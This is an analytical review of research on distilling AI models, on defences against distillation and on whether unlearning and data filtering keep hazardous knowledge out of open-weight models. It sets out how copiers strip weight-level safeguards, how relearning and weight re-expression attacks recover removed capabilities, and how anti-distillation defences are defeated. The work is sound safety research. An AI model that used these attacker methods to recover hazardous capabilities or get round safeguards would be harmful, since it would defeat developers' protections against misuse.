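OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a memo to a US congressional committee in February 2026. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, the company accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and warned that copied models often lack the original's safeguards. The warning is the reporter's paraphrase, and the article gives no measurements to support it.

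In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in their advisory on large-scale distillation of American AI models by Chinese developers, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three Anthropic had named. The agencies estimate that the companies extracted billions of tokens, which is a lot of text for fine-tuning but a small fraction of what Google used to pretrain even Gemma-2-2B. The student models in these cases were therefore almost certainly pretrained, and may have had hazardous knowledge before they learned anything from Claude or GPT.

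Safe-looking outputs can still be useful to an attacker training such students. Kaunismaa and colleagues reported in January 2026 that training open models on a safeguarded model's outputs recovered about 40% of the capability gap they measured. The safeguards restricted what the teacher would write, but not what a student could do with what it learned.

By October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) had reported early evidence that new countermeasures cut the data reaching copiers by around 90 to 99%. It describes the remaining danger as the copying of capabilities "without creating proportionally robust safeguards", which emphasizes the safeguards the new developer fails to build. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report, adds that Anthropic restricted access to Claude's reasoning, banned tens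 of thousands of accounts and named Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as a model whose developer had tried to copy Claude.

All of these measures depend on the provider controlling access to the model. Libon and colleagues observe that many providers have also stopped returning token probabilities, because the probabilities make a model easier to extract. A developer who publishes the weights gives up this control, so they have no accounts to ban and cannot withhold the probabilities.

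## Can a model be made hard to distill?

Because distillation removes weight-level safeguards, a developer might try to prevent distillation. One approach is to train the teacher so that its outputs are still correct but work poorly as training data for a student. The other leaves the teacher unchanged and alters its outputs before they reach the user, for instance by rewording answers or hiding the reasoning behind them.

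*ADS-C* (2026), a paper about protecting classifiers, notes that training-time defences require retraining and access to the original data, which can be impractical for a model already in use. But only training-time defences can remain in place when the weights are open, because rewording and filtering happen in the provider's software, and someone who downloads the weights runs the model with their own.

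Even a trained defence may be easy to remove. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, attach a small adapter to a language model whose own weights stay fixed. The adapter adds a correction to the logits:

new logits = original logits + δ × correction

The correction shifts probability towards plausible tokens that should make the text worse training data. The developer can adjust the strength of the defence by setting δ from 0 to 1, and at 0 the model is exactly the original. Anyone who had the weights could therefore turn the defence off by setting δ to 0. The developer of an open model would have to build the defence into weights that the model needs for its ordinary work.

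### The nasty teacher

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, did this with image classifiers. They first train an ordinary network A and fix its weights. They then train a second network T, the "nasty teacher", to minimize

L = CE(T) − ω τ² KL(T_τ ‖ A_τ)

CE is the cross-entropy, −ln of the probability T gives the correct class, so minimizing it keeps T accurate. The second term has a minus sign, so training pushes T's probabilities away from A's. Ma and colleagues compare the two networks at a high temperature τ (4 or 20). The factor τ² makes up for the weaker gradients at high temperatures, and ω sets the balance between the two terms.

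A model can be both accurate and hard to distill because accuracy depends only on which class it ranks first. A nasty teacher could still classify a BMW correctly while rating a carrot almost as likely and a garbage truck close to impossible. Someone who reads only the top answer would not notice, but a student trained on the full list of probabilities would learn false similarities between classes.

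The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The ordinary teacher scored 77.44% and the nasty one 77.42%.

| Student | No teacher | Ordinary teacher | Nasty teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 77.44 | 79.03 | 74.81 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 71.17 | 74.24 | 64.49 |
| MobileNetV2 | 69.12 | 73.11 | 3.45 |

Across three datasets, the nasty teachers were 0.02 to 2.60 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones. Students distilled from them scored 1.72 to 67.57 points lower than the same students trained with no teacher. A copier whose student scored 3.45% would train it without the teacher instead, and so would miss the four points that an ordinary teacher adds.

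The protection didn't last long. Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling the Undistillable*, recovered much of the lost learning from the same kind of outputs, with improvements of up to 68.63%. If that figure is in percentage points, it must come from a student that had collapsed, like MobileNetV2 in the table. Their results suggest that nasty training had distorted the relations between classes in the teacher's probabilities without erasing them. (They also proposed a stronger version of the defence.)

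Publishing the weights would probably weaken the protection further. Ma and colleagues observed that nasty training mainly changed the network's last layer, while the internal features that feed into it separated the classes much as before. Someone with the weights can see those features, which are hidden from users of a service.

For language models, a method called DOGe fine-tunes the teacher's output layer for a similar purpose. According to *Answer-then-Edit* (2026), it preserves the teacher's reasoning ability but lowers student performance by only 4.38%. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) tried to strengthen its effect, using Google's gemma-3-12b-it as the teacher. At the strongest setting before the outputs collapsed, answers to 20 school-level maths problems averaged 1,465 tokens, compared with 247 normally, and some degenerated into endless repetition. A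 student trained on unfiltered answers of this kind still reached 91%, because the early part of each answer was intact.

### Altering the outputs of a service

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested nine defences that alter a model's answers before they reach the user. The teacher was Qwen3-14B and the student Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both open models from Alibaba. For each defence, Jiang altered the teacher's answers to the same 10,000 questions on maths, programming and general subjects, then fine-tuned the student on the result.

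The table shows the strongest version of each defence. The last column gives the maths score of the altered answers themselves, which indicates how much each defence worsens answers for ordinary users. Three of its figures come from converting the percentage losses that Jiang reports.

| Change to the answers | Student, maths (%) | Student, programming (%) | Altered answers, maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
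| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Free paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 |
| Wrong answers to 30% of questions | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 |

Only removing the reasoning made much difference, and only in maths. Wrong answers mainly lowered the student's conversation score, from 8.20 to 7.63 on a ten-point scale.

The one strong result is hard to interpret. The teacher had already worked out its answers when Jiang removed the reasoning, so the removal alone shouldn't have made them wrong. The fall from 78.4% to 12.6% suggests that the procedure often removed or damaged the answer too, which would also have harmed the student. The weak results are hard to interpret for a different reason: Jiang compares the students' total scores rather than their gains from the teacher. The student was already a capable model,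 so it might have programmed well regardless of what the teacher's answers contained.

Jiang also used just one pair of related models and a simple copier, who asks each question once and trains on every answer unchanged. Libon and colleagues show that much depends on whether the copier trains on the answers unchanged. They argue that a test should state how many queries the copier can make, how many different prompts they have, and what they can send and see through the interface.

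Libon and colleagues' example is antidistillation sampling (ADS), which makes the teacher favour tokens that would make a student worse, according to calculations on a stand-in student. They tested it with a 7-billion-weight teacher, a 3-billion-weight student and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Against the simple copier, ADS lowers the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20%.

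These losses shrank as the copier became slightly more capable. Basic clean-up of the collected text made it useful for training again at every setting that left the teacher at least 70% accurate. With twice as many queries as prompts, the student recovered almost completely at the three mildest settings. Giving the copier one more form of input, which some providers allow, nearly cancelled the defence at all five settings.

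Libon and colleagues also suggest that a fair limit on a copier's queries is the number an honest user would need, which includes repeated questions because ADS makes some answers wrong. At the stronger settings, a copier within this limit recovered nearly all of the student's lost accuracy. Libon and colleagues warn that a defence tested only against a weak copier can be worse than none, because it gives the provider a false sense of security.

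Ngo and Chattopadhyay try to spare honest users by altering answers only for those a detector has flagged. Their method adds vectors to the teacher's internal activations to push its reasoning into one of four styles: informal notes, dense jargon, a false start or an irrelevant digression. With gemma-3-12b-it as the teacher, this lowered accuracy on GSM8K by roughly 9 to 11% for three student models and by 6 to 7% for the strongest student, Qwen3-8B. Losses on harder maths problems were similar.

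This defence depends on a detector that Ngo and Chattopadhyay didn't build or test. They found that students performed markedly worse only when at least 75% of their training answers were altered. With half or fewer altered, the students learned about as well as from unaltered answers. Ngo and Chattopadhyay also found that a capable language model could rewrite the altered answers into good training material.

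Other results are mixed. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) describes a learned matrix that transforms the teacher's logits. It lowered accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 8.79% for the students the researchers had used to design it, but by only 4.52% for others. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports a defence that withstood the adaptive copiers in its tests. One copier gave more weight to the informative steps in each piece of reasoning, which made the student worse. However, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a defence's effect can disappear when the copier then trains the student with rewards for correct answers.

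### Can an answer be useful to a reader but not to a student?

Jiang attributes the failures to a basic conflict. Distillation copies the same mapping from questions to answers that makes a model valuable to its users. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof. Leaving out steps would hinder someone trying to copy the model's ability to prove theorems, but it would equally hinder a researcher who needed the proof.

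Jiang presents this as an experimental pattern, not a proven impossibility. The nasty teacher seems to be an exception, because its top answer is right while its other probabilities are misleading. But a copier can ignore those probabilities and train on the top answers alone, so the defence can at most limit the student to the information that someone reading the answers gets. The misleading probabilities also harm honest users, since many applications need the scores for every class, as Jandial and colleagues note.

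With text, the reader and the student receive the same words but use them differently. A person can skip a digression, whereas ordinary training makes the student imitate every word. In the tests by Ngo and Chattopadhyay, irrelevant digressions lowered one student's accuracy on GSM8K by up to 32%, even though the teacher was more accurate in that style than in any of the others. But a capable language model can also skip digressions, which is why rewriting the answers worked. If a reader can find the useful part of an answer, a good enough program can probably find it too and turn it into a training example.

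Defences that try to preserve accuracy may still make a model unpleasant to use. Dao and colleagues found that ADS sometimes produced correct final answers after reasoning that switched languages or broke into meaningless fragments. In Ngo and Chattopadhyay's tests, 19.48% of ADS responses had no final answer, compared with 1.03% for their own method.

Useful answers differ in how much they teach a student model. If someone asks whether 9,991 is prime, "no" is a complete answer but conveys at most one bit of information. Adding that 9,991 is 97 × 103 gives the student more to learn from, and explaining how to find those factors gives it more still. A provider can therefore slow copying by giving short answers, but users who want the explanation won't get it.

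### What raising the cost can achieve

A defence that doesn't stop a determined copier can still make copying more expensive. If the copier needs twice as many queries, the bill doubles and the provider has more activity to detect. Rewriting the answers requires running another model. Ngo and Chattopadhyay present their method only as a low-cost deterrent. Whether the added expense deters a copier depends on the alternatives, so Libon and colleagues recommend comparing the copier's budget with the cost of the next-best option, such as training a comparable model from scratch.

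Much of this extra cost disappears when the weights are open. The copier pays only for computing and can train on the teacher's full probabilities, whereas the copiers in *DistillGuard*, the ADS study and the style experiments received only text. Teacher scrambling, which Dionicio and colleagues proposed for open models, has to work under these harder conditions. *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes making capability depend on internal constraints, but it includes no experiments and does not claim to protect against unrestricted access to the weights.

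Javaheri and colleagues are more optimistic about defences restricted to a dangerous subject, such as refusing cybersecurity questions, because the loss of usefulness is acceptable. Unlearning a dangerous capability also avoids the conflict, since the developer doesn't want readers to have those answers. Preserving a weight-level protection is much harder, because the developer would have to make the model's ordinary abilities hard to copy while keeping them useful to everyone else.

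If a developer did make a model hard to distill, the defence would also interfere with distillation after unlearning. A nasty teacher would hamper the training of a fresh student or UNDO's damaged copy just as it hampers the training of a copier's student. The developer can avoid this by unlearning and distilling first, then adding the defence to the finished student. This would add another round of training, after which the developer should repeat the relearning attack.

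People who download the model don't have that choice. If they wanted to unlearn another capability and distill the result, or to make a smaller version, they would have to train the new network on outputs designed to make distillation work poorly.

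## What does distillation cost the developer and the attacker?

A developer who wants to remove a capability from a finished model has four main options: unlearn it, unlearn it and partly rebuild the model with UNDO, distill the unlearned model into a fresh student, or retrain on filtered data. Unlearning alone takes by far the least compute and is the easiest to reverse. The compute needed for the other three differs less than it first appears.

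### Compute, labels and lost performance

Lee and colleagues claim that UNDO can match retraining on filtered data with 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. They base this on models with 100 million and 300 million weights. They also count compute in training steps, which leaves out the compute the teacher uses to process every text the student trains on.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, an Apple study of models with up to 12.6 billion weights, give a formula that includes this work. If the teacher already exists, the number of arithmetic operations is approximately

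3 · F(N_S) · D + F(N_T) · D

F(N) is the number of operations a model with N weights uses to process one token, roughly 2N. N_S and N_T are the numbers of weights in the student and teacher, and D is the number of tokens. The student's term has a factor of three because training requires calculating gradients, while the teacher only makes predictions. If the two models are the same size, distillation takes 4 · F · D operations and ordinary training takes 3 · F · D, so distillation takes a third more computation per token.

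The table applies this correction to the small-model results. Retraining on filtered data counts as 100%, and the figures assume that every step processes the same amount of text.

| Method | Student's training | Compute with teacher | Resistance to relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt alone | under 1% | under 1% | Low |
| UNDO, α = 0.6 | 20–35% | 27–47% | Partial |
| UNDO, strongest setting | 60–80% | 80–107% | Equal to filtered retraining |
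| Unlearn-and-Distill | 100% | 133% | At best, nearly equal to filtered retraining |
| Filtered retraining | 100% | 100% | Standard of comparison |

Counting the compute used for the teacher, UNDO's strongest setting saves at most a fifth of the compute needed for retraining and may save none. Unlearn-and-Distill uses more compute than retraining. A developer who wants several students can store the teacher's outputs and reuse them, which spreads the extra compute across the students. For a single student, the main benefit is needing fewer labels.

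That saving looks large. For a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, data filtering requires a decision about all 2 trillion, while 0.01% is 200 million. Unlearning in the Gemma test used much less, about a million tokens over 90 steps on batches of 40 short texts.

People don't have to make all those decisions, however. Fabien Roger pointed out that a developer can label a small sample and train a classifier on it to sort the rest. By the formula above, a classifier a tenth the size of the model would add only about 3% to the compute needed for retraining. The classifier would make mistakes, whereas the researchers in the small experiments could filter perfectly because they knew which texts were Korean. A fair comparison would test unlearning and distillation against an imperfect filter built from the same few labels, but Lee and his co-authors didn't run one.

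The model can lose performance during both unlearning and distillation. In the arithmetic setting, MaxEnt lowered the teacher's performance on addition and subtraction by eight percentage points. A student that stops training at 95% of that teacher's performance could lose another four points and end at 75.5%. Retraining on filtered data avoids both losses, though the filter may also remove useful material.

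A developer can also prepare for removal before pretraining. In *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, Bruce Lee describes gradient routing, which confines what a model learns about a chosen subject to a small, designated set of weights. The developer can later delete those weights with little compute, but has to choose the subject before training starts.

### A rough estimate for Gemma

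The Gemma test took little compute because the student trained on only 300 million tokens. If Gemma-2-2B needed the same share of its pretraining text as the small models did at α = 0.6, it would have to train on 400 to 700 billion tokens.

Lee and colleagues report that an UNDO run on Gemma took about seven hours on one Nvidia H200, a data-center processor. The table's estimates are rough extrapolations that scale this time in proportion to the number of tokens. Those in the last column are for 100 processors, on the assumption that they can divide the work perfectly.

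| Share of pretraining text | Tokens | Hours on one H200 | Days on 100 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015% (actual run) | 300 million | 7 | under 0.01 |
| 20% | 400 billion | 9,300 | 4 |
| 35% | 700 billion | 16,300 | 7 |
| 100% (fresh student) | 2 trillion | 46,700 | 19 |

A company that pretrains its own models could afford this, but many academic groups could not. The compute needed also rises quickly with model size, because larger models usually train on more text. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), the 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 was trained on 8 trillion tokens. With about 4.5 times the weights and four times the text, it would need around 18 times the compute, or 170,000 to 290,000 hours.

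The share of text is the least certain part of the estimate. The small language model was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, and Gemma-2-2B on about 1,000. Additional text helps a model less and less, so Gemma might regain most of its ability with a smaller share. But removing hazardous biology might require more damage than α = 0.6 causes, which would lengthen the recovery.

### Is UNDO worth its price?

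Roger complained that UNDO gets only halfway to the robustness of data filtering for about 30% of the compute. The 30% may be too low, because if it counts only training steps, adding the teacher's compute raises it to 40%. He also thought that UNDO at half the compute of retraining would save little compared with full distillation, protect less, and add risk to an expensive operation.

Lee replied that no such compromise had existed before, and that the score makes UNDO look weaker than it is because the simulated attacker was so strong. Roger agreed about the score. He also expected UNDO to help against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) even at 1% of pretraining compute, though the researchers had not tested that.

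They also cautioned against treating 30% as fixed, since a company may have faster ways to distill. One person in the discussion had expected full distillation to take about a tenth as much compute as pretraining. It took about as much, which also surprised one of the researchers. The researcher suggested that a temperature other than 1 might have worked faster, or that the original models had received too little training, which made the compute needed for pretraining look low.

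Busbridge and colleagues found that a temperature of 1 produced the best students, which counts against the first explanation. They also cite a rule of thumb that a model uses compute best at about 20 tokens per weight. The arithmetic models were far short of this, with about one token for every three weights. But the small language model was close to 20, so the second explanation, too little training, can't easily explain the cost in that case.

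Roger found UNDO more persuasive as a way to do trial runs. A developer who filters data learns how well the filter worked only after training a whole model, so every correction requires another full training run. Roger accepted that an UNDO run at about 10% of the compute could make a full distillation less risky. But if the trial model relearned the capability quickly, the developer would struggle to tell why, because the capability might have survived in the old weights or come through the teacher's predictions. Distilling into a small fresh network would be a cleaner test, because the student could get the capability only from the teacher's predictions.

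Whether distillation is worth the compute depends on who can change the weights. Lee writes in his essay that suppression, which takes less compute, may be enough for some threats. A company that keeps its weights private and controls fine-tuning has less reason to distill a model than one that publishes them. If careful unlearning can last without distillation, as *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* reports, even a developer that publishes its weights might avoid most of that compute.

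### Developers who distill anyway

For a developer who already plans to distill a large model into a small one, the extra work is mainly unlearning the teacher and testing the student. Lee sees this as a rare case where commercial incentives favour safety.

Distillation is common in pretraining. Busbridge and colleagues report that it produced more capable models than ordinary pretraining in four model families: Google's Gemma and Gemini, Minitron, and Apple's AFM. They cite the Gemma 2 report for Gemma and Gemini. They also cite a study that found the opposite. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) describes growing use of distillation by leading developers, citing the Gemma 3 report and a 2026 report from Meta Superintelligence Labs.

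Safety training is usually part of post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Lee and his co-authors say that distillation typically comes before post-training. A smaller model is cheaper to post-train, and the developer can then change the post-training without distilling again. However, leading developers use teachers that have already been through post-training, according to a report by He and colleagues. In such cases, distillation comes after the teacher's safety training and before the student's.

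Existing distillation methods don't automatically make unlearning last, because many also train the student directly on the text. The method of He and colleagues trains the student on both the teacher's probabilities and the token that actually comes next. Suppose a teacher has unlearned Korean and gives the Korean token that comes next a probability of 1 in 256,000. If the two signals have equal weight, the student's target for that token is still about 0.5, so the student learns Korean from the text. The developer would have to use only the teacher's signal, at least on hazardous text, or filter that text out.

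Switch Distillation, which He and colleagues propose, would make this problem worse. It measures the entropy of the teacher's predictions, which is low when the teacher puts most of the probability on a few tokens and highest when it gives every token the same probability. The student learns from the teacher where entropy is low and from the text everywhere else. MaxEnt makes the teacher's entropy as high as possible on forget data, so Switch Distillation would tend to train the student directly on the forget text.

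Learning only from the teacher may reduce performance. In tests by He and colleagues on fresh students with a billion weights, a moderate share of distillation improved both reasoning and recall of facts, but recall began to fall at higher shares. Busbridge and colleagues, however, found that pure distillation performed about as well as the best mixture.

The student's starting weights matter too. He et al. mainly study mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses a smaller, carefully chosen set of texts. Their student had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens when mid-training began. If those tokens included the unwanted material, unlearning the teacher would not remove the latent capability in the student's weights.

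Developers may also publish more than one version of a model. Google DeepMind offers Gemma 4's weights from both before and after instruction training. If a developer unlearned and distilled only the later version, anyone could download the earlier one with the capability intact.

### What copying costs an attacker

An attacker who distills a protected model into a fresh student has to teach the student everything, including grammar, common facts and how to follow an argument. Fine-tuning the protected model leaves nearly all of that in place. In the small language setting, the relearning attack used about 8 million tokens, while a fresh student trained on about 2 billion. Including the teacher's computation, distillation took over 300 times as much compute as relearning. The difference would be far larger for a student trained on as much text as Gemma-2-2B.

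Having a teacher saves the attacker some compute. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation from an existing teacher gives better results than ordinary training for the same compute, up to a limit that rises with the student's size. Beyond that limit, ordinary training does at least as well. Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who could distill a full-size copy with all the original's abilities. The finding supports this exclusion, because such attackers would need a budget close to a model developer's. The exclusion is harder to defend when the attacker needs only a smaller or less capable copy.

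Training a smaller student takes much less compute. If the teacher has 20 billion weights, the formula implies that a student with 2 billion weights needs about a third as much compute per token as a full-size one, rather than a tenth, because the attacker still has to run the whole teacher. If the student also trains on a tenth of the text, in line with the rule of 20 tokens per weight, the total falls to about 3%. But the small student will be less capable. Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher eventually makes a student worse, because the student can no longer imitate it well.

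An attacker needs less text to train a copy that covers fewer subjects. But that copy lacks the model's other abilities, and many dangerous tasks depend on broad reasoning and background knowledge.

The attacker saves the most by starting from an unprotected pretrained model, because this student has already learned the language and many facts and only needs training that moves it closer to the teacher. In He and colleagues' experiments, mid-training used 60 billion tokens, 1.5% of the number the student had already been trained on. With a 7-billion-weight teacher, Switch Distillation produced a student that scored 71% higher on reasoning than one that continued ordinary training on the same text.

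He and colleagues found that standard distillation during mid-training improved a student's reasoning but slowed its learning of facts, compared with ordinary training. They trace this to the teacher's confidence. When they sorted factual questions by the entropy of the teacher's predictions, a student at the end of ordinary pretraining knew 67% of the answers in the lowest-entropy fifth but only 5% in the highest-entropy fifth. The teacher therefore gave weak guidance on most of the facts the student still had to learn. An attacker might thus copy a protected model's methods of reasoning more easily than its rare technical knowledge, though He and colleagues did not test protected models.

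### When an unprotected model is good enough

Copying a protected model makes sense for an attacker only if the model can do something useful that unprotected open models can't. If an unprotected model of similar ability exists, the attacker can fine-tune it directly. Distilling the protected model into it would add little, since it would already have most of the protected model's abilities.

A protected model might be much better at one dangerous task than an unprotected model with similar scores on general tests, which could justify distilling only that ability. But if the protected model's developer has removed hazardous knowledge that the unprotected model still has, the unprotected model is the better choice for an attacker, even if it is somewhat weaker overall.

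Simpler attacks worked on every open model that Hossain and colleagues tested, so attackers currently seldom need to spend compute on distilling a model to get around its refusals. Distillation would become attractive if a developer published a model that withstood fine-tuning and was much more capable than every unprotected alternative. Even then, an attacker could avoid the expense by waiting for another developer to publish an equally capable unprotected model.

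## Does slow relearning show that a capability is gone?

The case for distilling an unlearned model rests mainly on Lee and colleagues' measurements of relearning speed. A model may relearn slowly because it has nothing left to recover, or for other reasons. Even a model that never had the capability can learn it.

### The oracle learns too

In the arithmetic setting, the oracle had never trained on multiplication or division problems, but under the strongest attack it reached about 50% accuracy on them, compared with the reference model's 86.75%. The attack used about 2 million tokens, roughly 2% of what the reference model had trained on.

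The task's small size helps explain this. If both numbers lie between 1 and 20, there are only 400 pairs to multiply, and the division problems use the same products in reverse. The oracle could already read numbers and add them, so it had little left to learn from the attacker's training.

Even perfect removal therefore can't prevent an attacker from training a capability back into the model. At most, it makes the attacker do as much training as it would take to teach the capability for the first time.

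Some models take longer to relearn a capability than a new network takes to learn it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a network that first learned sequences governed by rules at several levels and then stopped using some of those rules during fine-tuning. When the network was trained on the original kind of sequence again, the suppressed rules at levels two to four returned much faster than a network with random weights could learn them. Only long fine-tuning removed this advantage. At the lowest level, however, a random network learned the rules within very few steps, while the fine-tuned network took longer because it first had to undo the suppression. Judged by relearning speed alone, the fine-tuned network would seem to have retained nothing of those lowest-level rules.

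Distilled students may have a similar handicap, because they copy their teacher's suppression. An attacker has to reverse the MaxEnt student's near-uniform predictions on Korean, which could explain some of the student's slow relearning but not the result of the oracle-matching experiment, where the teacher had suppressed nothing.

### Results depend on the attack

Lee and colleagues keep the best score from any learning rate at each checkpoint, so one curve can combine several attacks and score higher overall than any one of them. This makes the test strict in one respect, but the attacks on the small models stop after 500 steps, and every attack the paper describes includes forget data.

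That leaves out attacks that use only harmless data, which revived forgotten material in tests by Siddiqui, Chen and their colleagues. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content in this way, and identifies syntax as a hidden cause. The sentence structure of an attacker's data may therefore matter as well as its subject.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined how unrelated training can restore erased knowledge. The weights might drift more or less at random until the old knowledge works again, or the training might reverse the earlier erasure. To tell these apart, the study measured how much of the weight change ran parallel to the change from erasure. The weights consistently moved along that line, which is evidence for reversal rather than random drift.

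A fresh student's weights have not gone through an erasure, so this kind of reversal shouldn't affect it. Fine-tuning the students from the language experiment on English alone would test this with little compute. English text can't teach Korean, so a marked improvement in Korean would suggest a latent capability.

Lee and colleagues used only relearning attacks, and they acknowledge that other methods might recover the knowledge. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, reports recovering supposedly forgotten knowledge from unlearned models through prompts alone. A fresh student should resist such prompts if it never acquired the knowledge, but slow relearning doesn't show that it would.

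*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) proposes a measure of how accessible forgotten knowledge still is inside a model, which can serve as a warning sign without an attack. Models with higher accessibility needed fewer fine-tuning steps to recover the knowledge, with a rank correlation of −0.70, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. However, the measure didn't show which facts would return, so a developer could use it to choose between several unlearned models but not to certify that a particular fact was gone.

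### Filtered models at a larger scale

The oracles in these experiments had at most 300 million weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to hazardous biology. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms.

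O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the main part of pretraining and 9.36% of a shorter final stage. A looser version used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless in the final stage, and removed only 4.96% there. All the models, filtered or not, trained on 550 billion tokens. They found no loss of unrelated abilities, and running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

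O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of biology text for about 10,000 steps. That is 20 times as many steps as in the attacks on the small models, and nearly 40 times as many tokens as in the Korean attack. The filtered models resisted relearning throughout. O'Brien and colleagues say these models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with existing post-training defences.

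They also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles. This didn't change the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

The study also exposes a weakness in WMDP, the usual test of relearning. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model under attack could therefore gain about 20 points by learning such shortcuts, without recovering any knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues excluded questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, leaving 868. They also ran a test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Lee and colleagues used the complete WMDP sets to test Gemma, so some of the relearning they measured may have been better guessing.

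O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that 10,000 steps is enough. The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training material may be harder to get than computing power. Making the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. They leave open how the effort of assembling such material relates to the attack's success.

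Their attack was also limited to a single learning rate, and its text came from the same 24,453 documents that had supplied the filter's key terms, so the filter and the attack were unusually well matched in subject. An attacker using different text might find knowledge that the filter had missed, or teach the model the subject more efficiently.

### The same outputs at a different speed

*Deep Ignorance* presents slow relearning as a result of missing knowledge. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that missing knowledge doesn't guarantee slow relearning. With spectral deformation, a method from other work led by Domenic Rosati, a developer slows training by changing the weights without changing the outputs. An attacker can speed training up with the same kind of change.

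In the earlier network with one hidden unit, weights of 10 and 0.1 give the same outputs as two weights of 1. But the sum of the squared weights, which determines how far a small step moves the output, is about 100 instead of 2. At a learning rate of 0.1, the lopsided network overshot. At 0.001, the same step raises the output by 0.002 in the balanced network and by 0.1 in the lopsided one, so the lopsided network learns 50 times as fast.

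Rosati and colleagues ask whether a developer could certify slow relearning by proving that a model contains no information about the removed material. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another and is zero if the two are statistically independent. For data filtering, they consider the information the released weights contain about the excluded data. For unlearning, they consider the information the model's internal representation contains about the correct answers.

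Rewriting the weights, as in the network with one hidden unit, can change how fast the network learns without changing either quantity. A guarantee based only on these two quantities would therefore have to hold for the fastest-learning version of the network that an attacker could reach.

Even if a model's outputs contain no information about the correct answers, that doesn't guarantee that relearning will take more than one training step. In another example, the input x is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is x, and the model outputs ax with a = 0. Its output is always 0, which reveals nothing about the answer, and a developer could arrive at this model without using any of the excluded data. The error is half the squared difference between the output and the answer, so its gradient at a = 0 is −1. One step with a learning rate of 1 changes a to 1, which makes every answer correct.

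If the output is abx instead, a model with starting weights a = 0 and b = 1 also answers perfectly after one step. A model with a = b = 0 never learns, because both gradients are zero. This difference arises even though, at the start, the two models have identical outputs and neither contains any information about the answers.

These examples work because the input already contains the answer, and the model only needs to connect it to the output. A large language model is less convenient for an attacker, but it also learns many useful features from harmless text, so removing documents about a dangerous subject doesn't remove everything that would help a model learn it.

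### Testing the filtered models again

Rosati and colleagues tested the argument on two models from *Deep Ignorance*, one unfiltered and one with the strict filter. They fine-tuned both on 1,172 WMDP biology questions in one pass of 293 updates. They then repeated the attack on versions with different weights but the same outputs. Making these versions required no training or data.

The table shows average accuracy after the attack, first on questions from the training set and then on 100 others. The last column gives the median number of updates before training accuracy first reached 60%.

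| Model | Training questions | Other questions | Updates to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, re-expressed to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, re-expressed to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Re-expression removed the filtered model's disadvantage on the training questions. It also made the unfiltered model recover more slowly than the filtered one, although the unfiltered model still had all its knowledge. The order in which the models recovered in this attack therefore didn't reliably show which had learned the biology.

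The result on the other questions is less complete. The gap between the unfiltered and filtered models fell from 14.7 points to 6.0. With 100 questions, a 6-point gap is about six answers, too few to show whether filtering still had an effect.

The comparison also favors the filtered model, because Rosati and colleagues report a faster version of it but not of the unfiltered model. An attacker could try to speed up either one, and a gap might reappear if the unfiltered model also became faster.

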